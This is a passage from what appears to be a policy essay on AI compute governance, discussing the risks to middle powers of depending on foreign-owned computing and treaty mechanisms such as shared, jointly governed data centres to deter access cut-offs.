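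But access that the host can withdraw is weaker than ownership. Abecassis and colleagues advise middle powers to minimise their use of foreign-owned computing, because renting it creates vulnerabilities that grow over time. Their concern has some support in the paper on compute providers, which counts foreign developers' reliance on American technology as an advantage for the United States, partly because it reduces their incentive to build alternatives with less American oversight.

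The treaty could guard against a cut-off like the one in June 2026 by placing the shared centres in several countries and letting the users' governments vote on how to run them. It could also let a state that lost access build up to its full quota at home. That right would mainly deter cut-offs, because a large data centre takes years to build.
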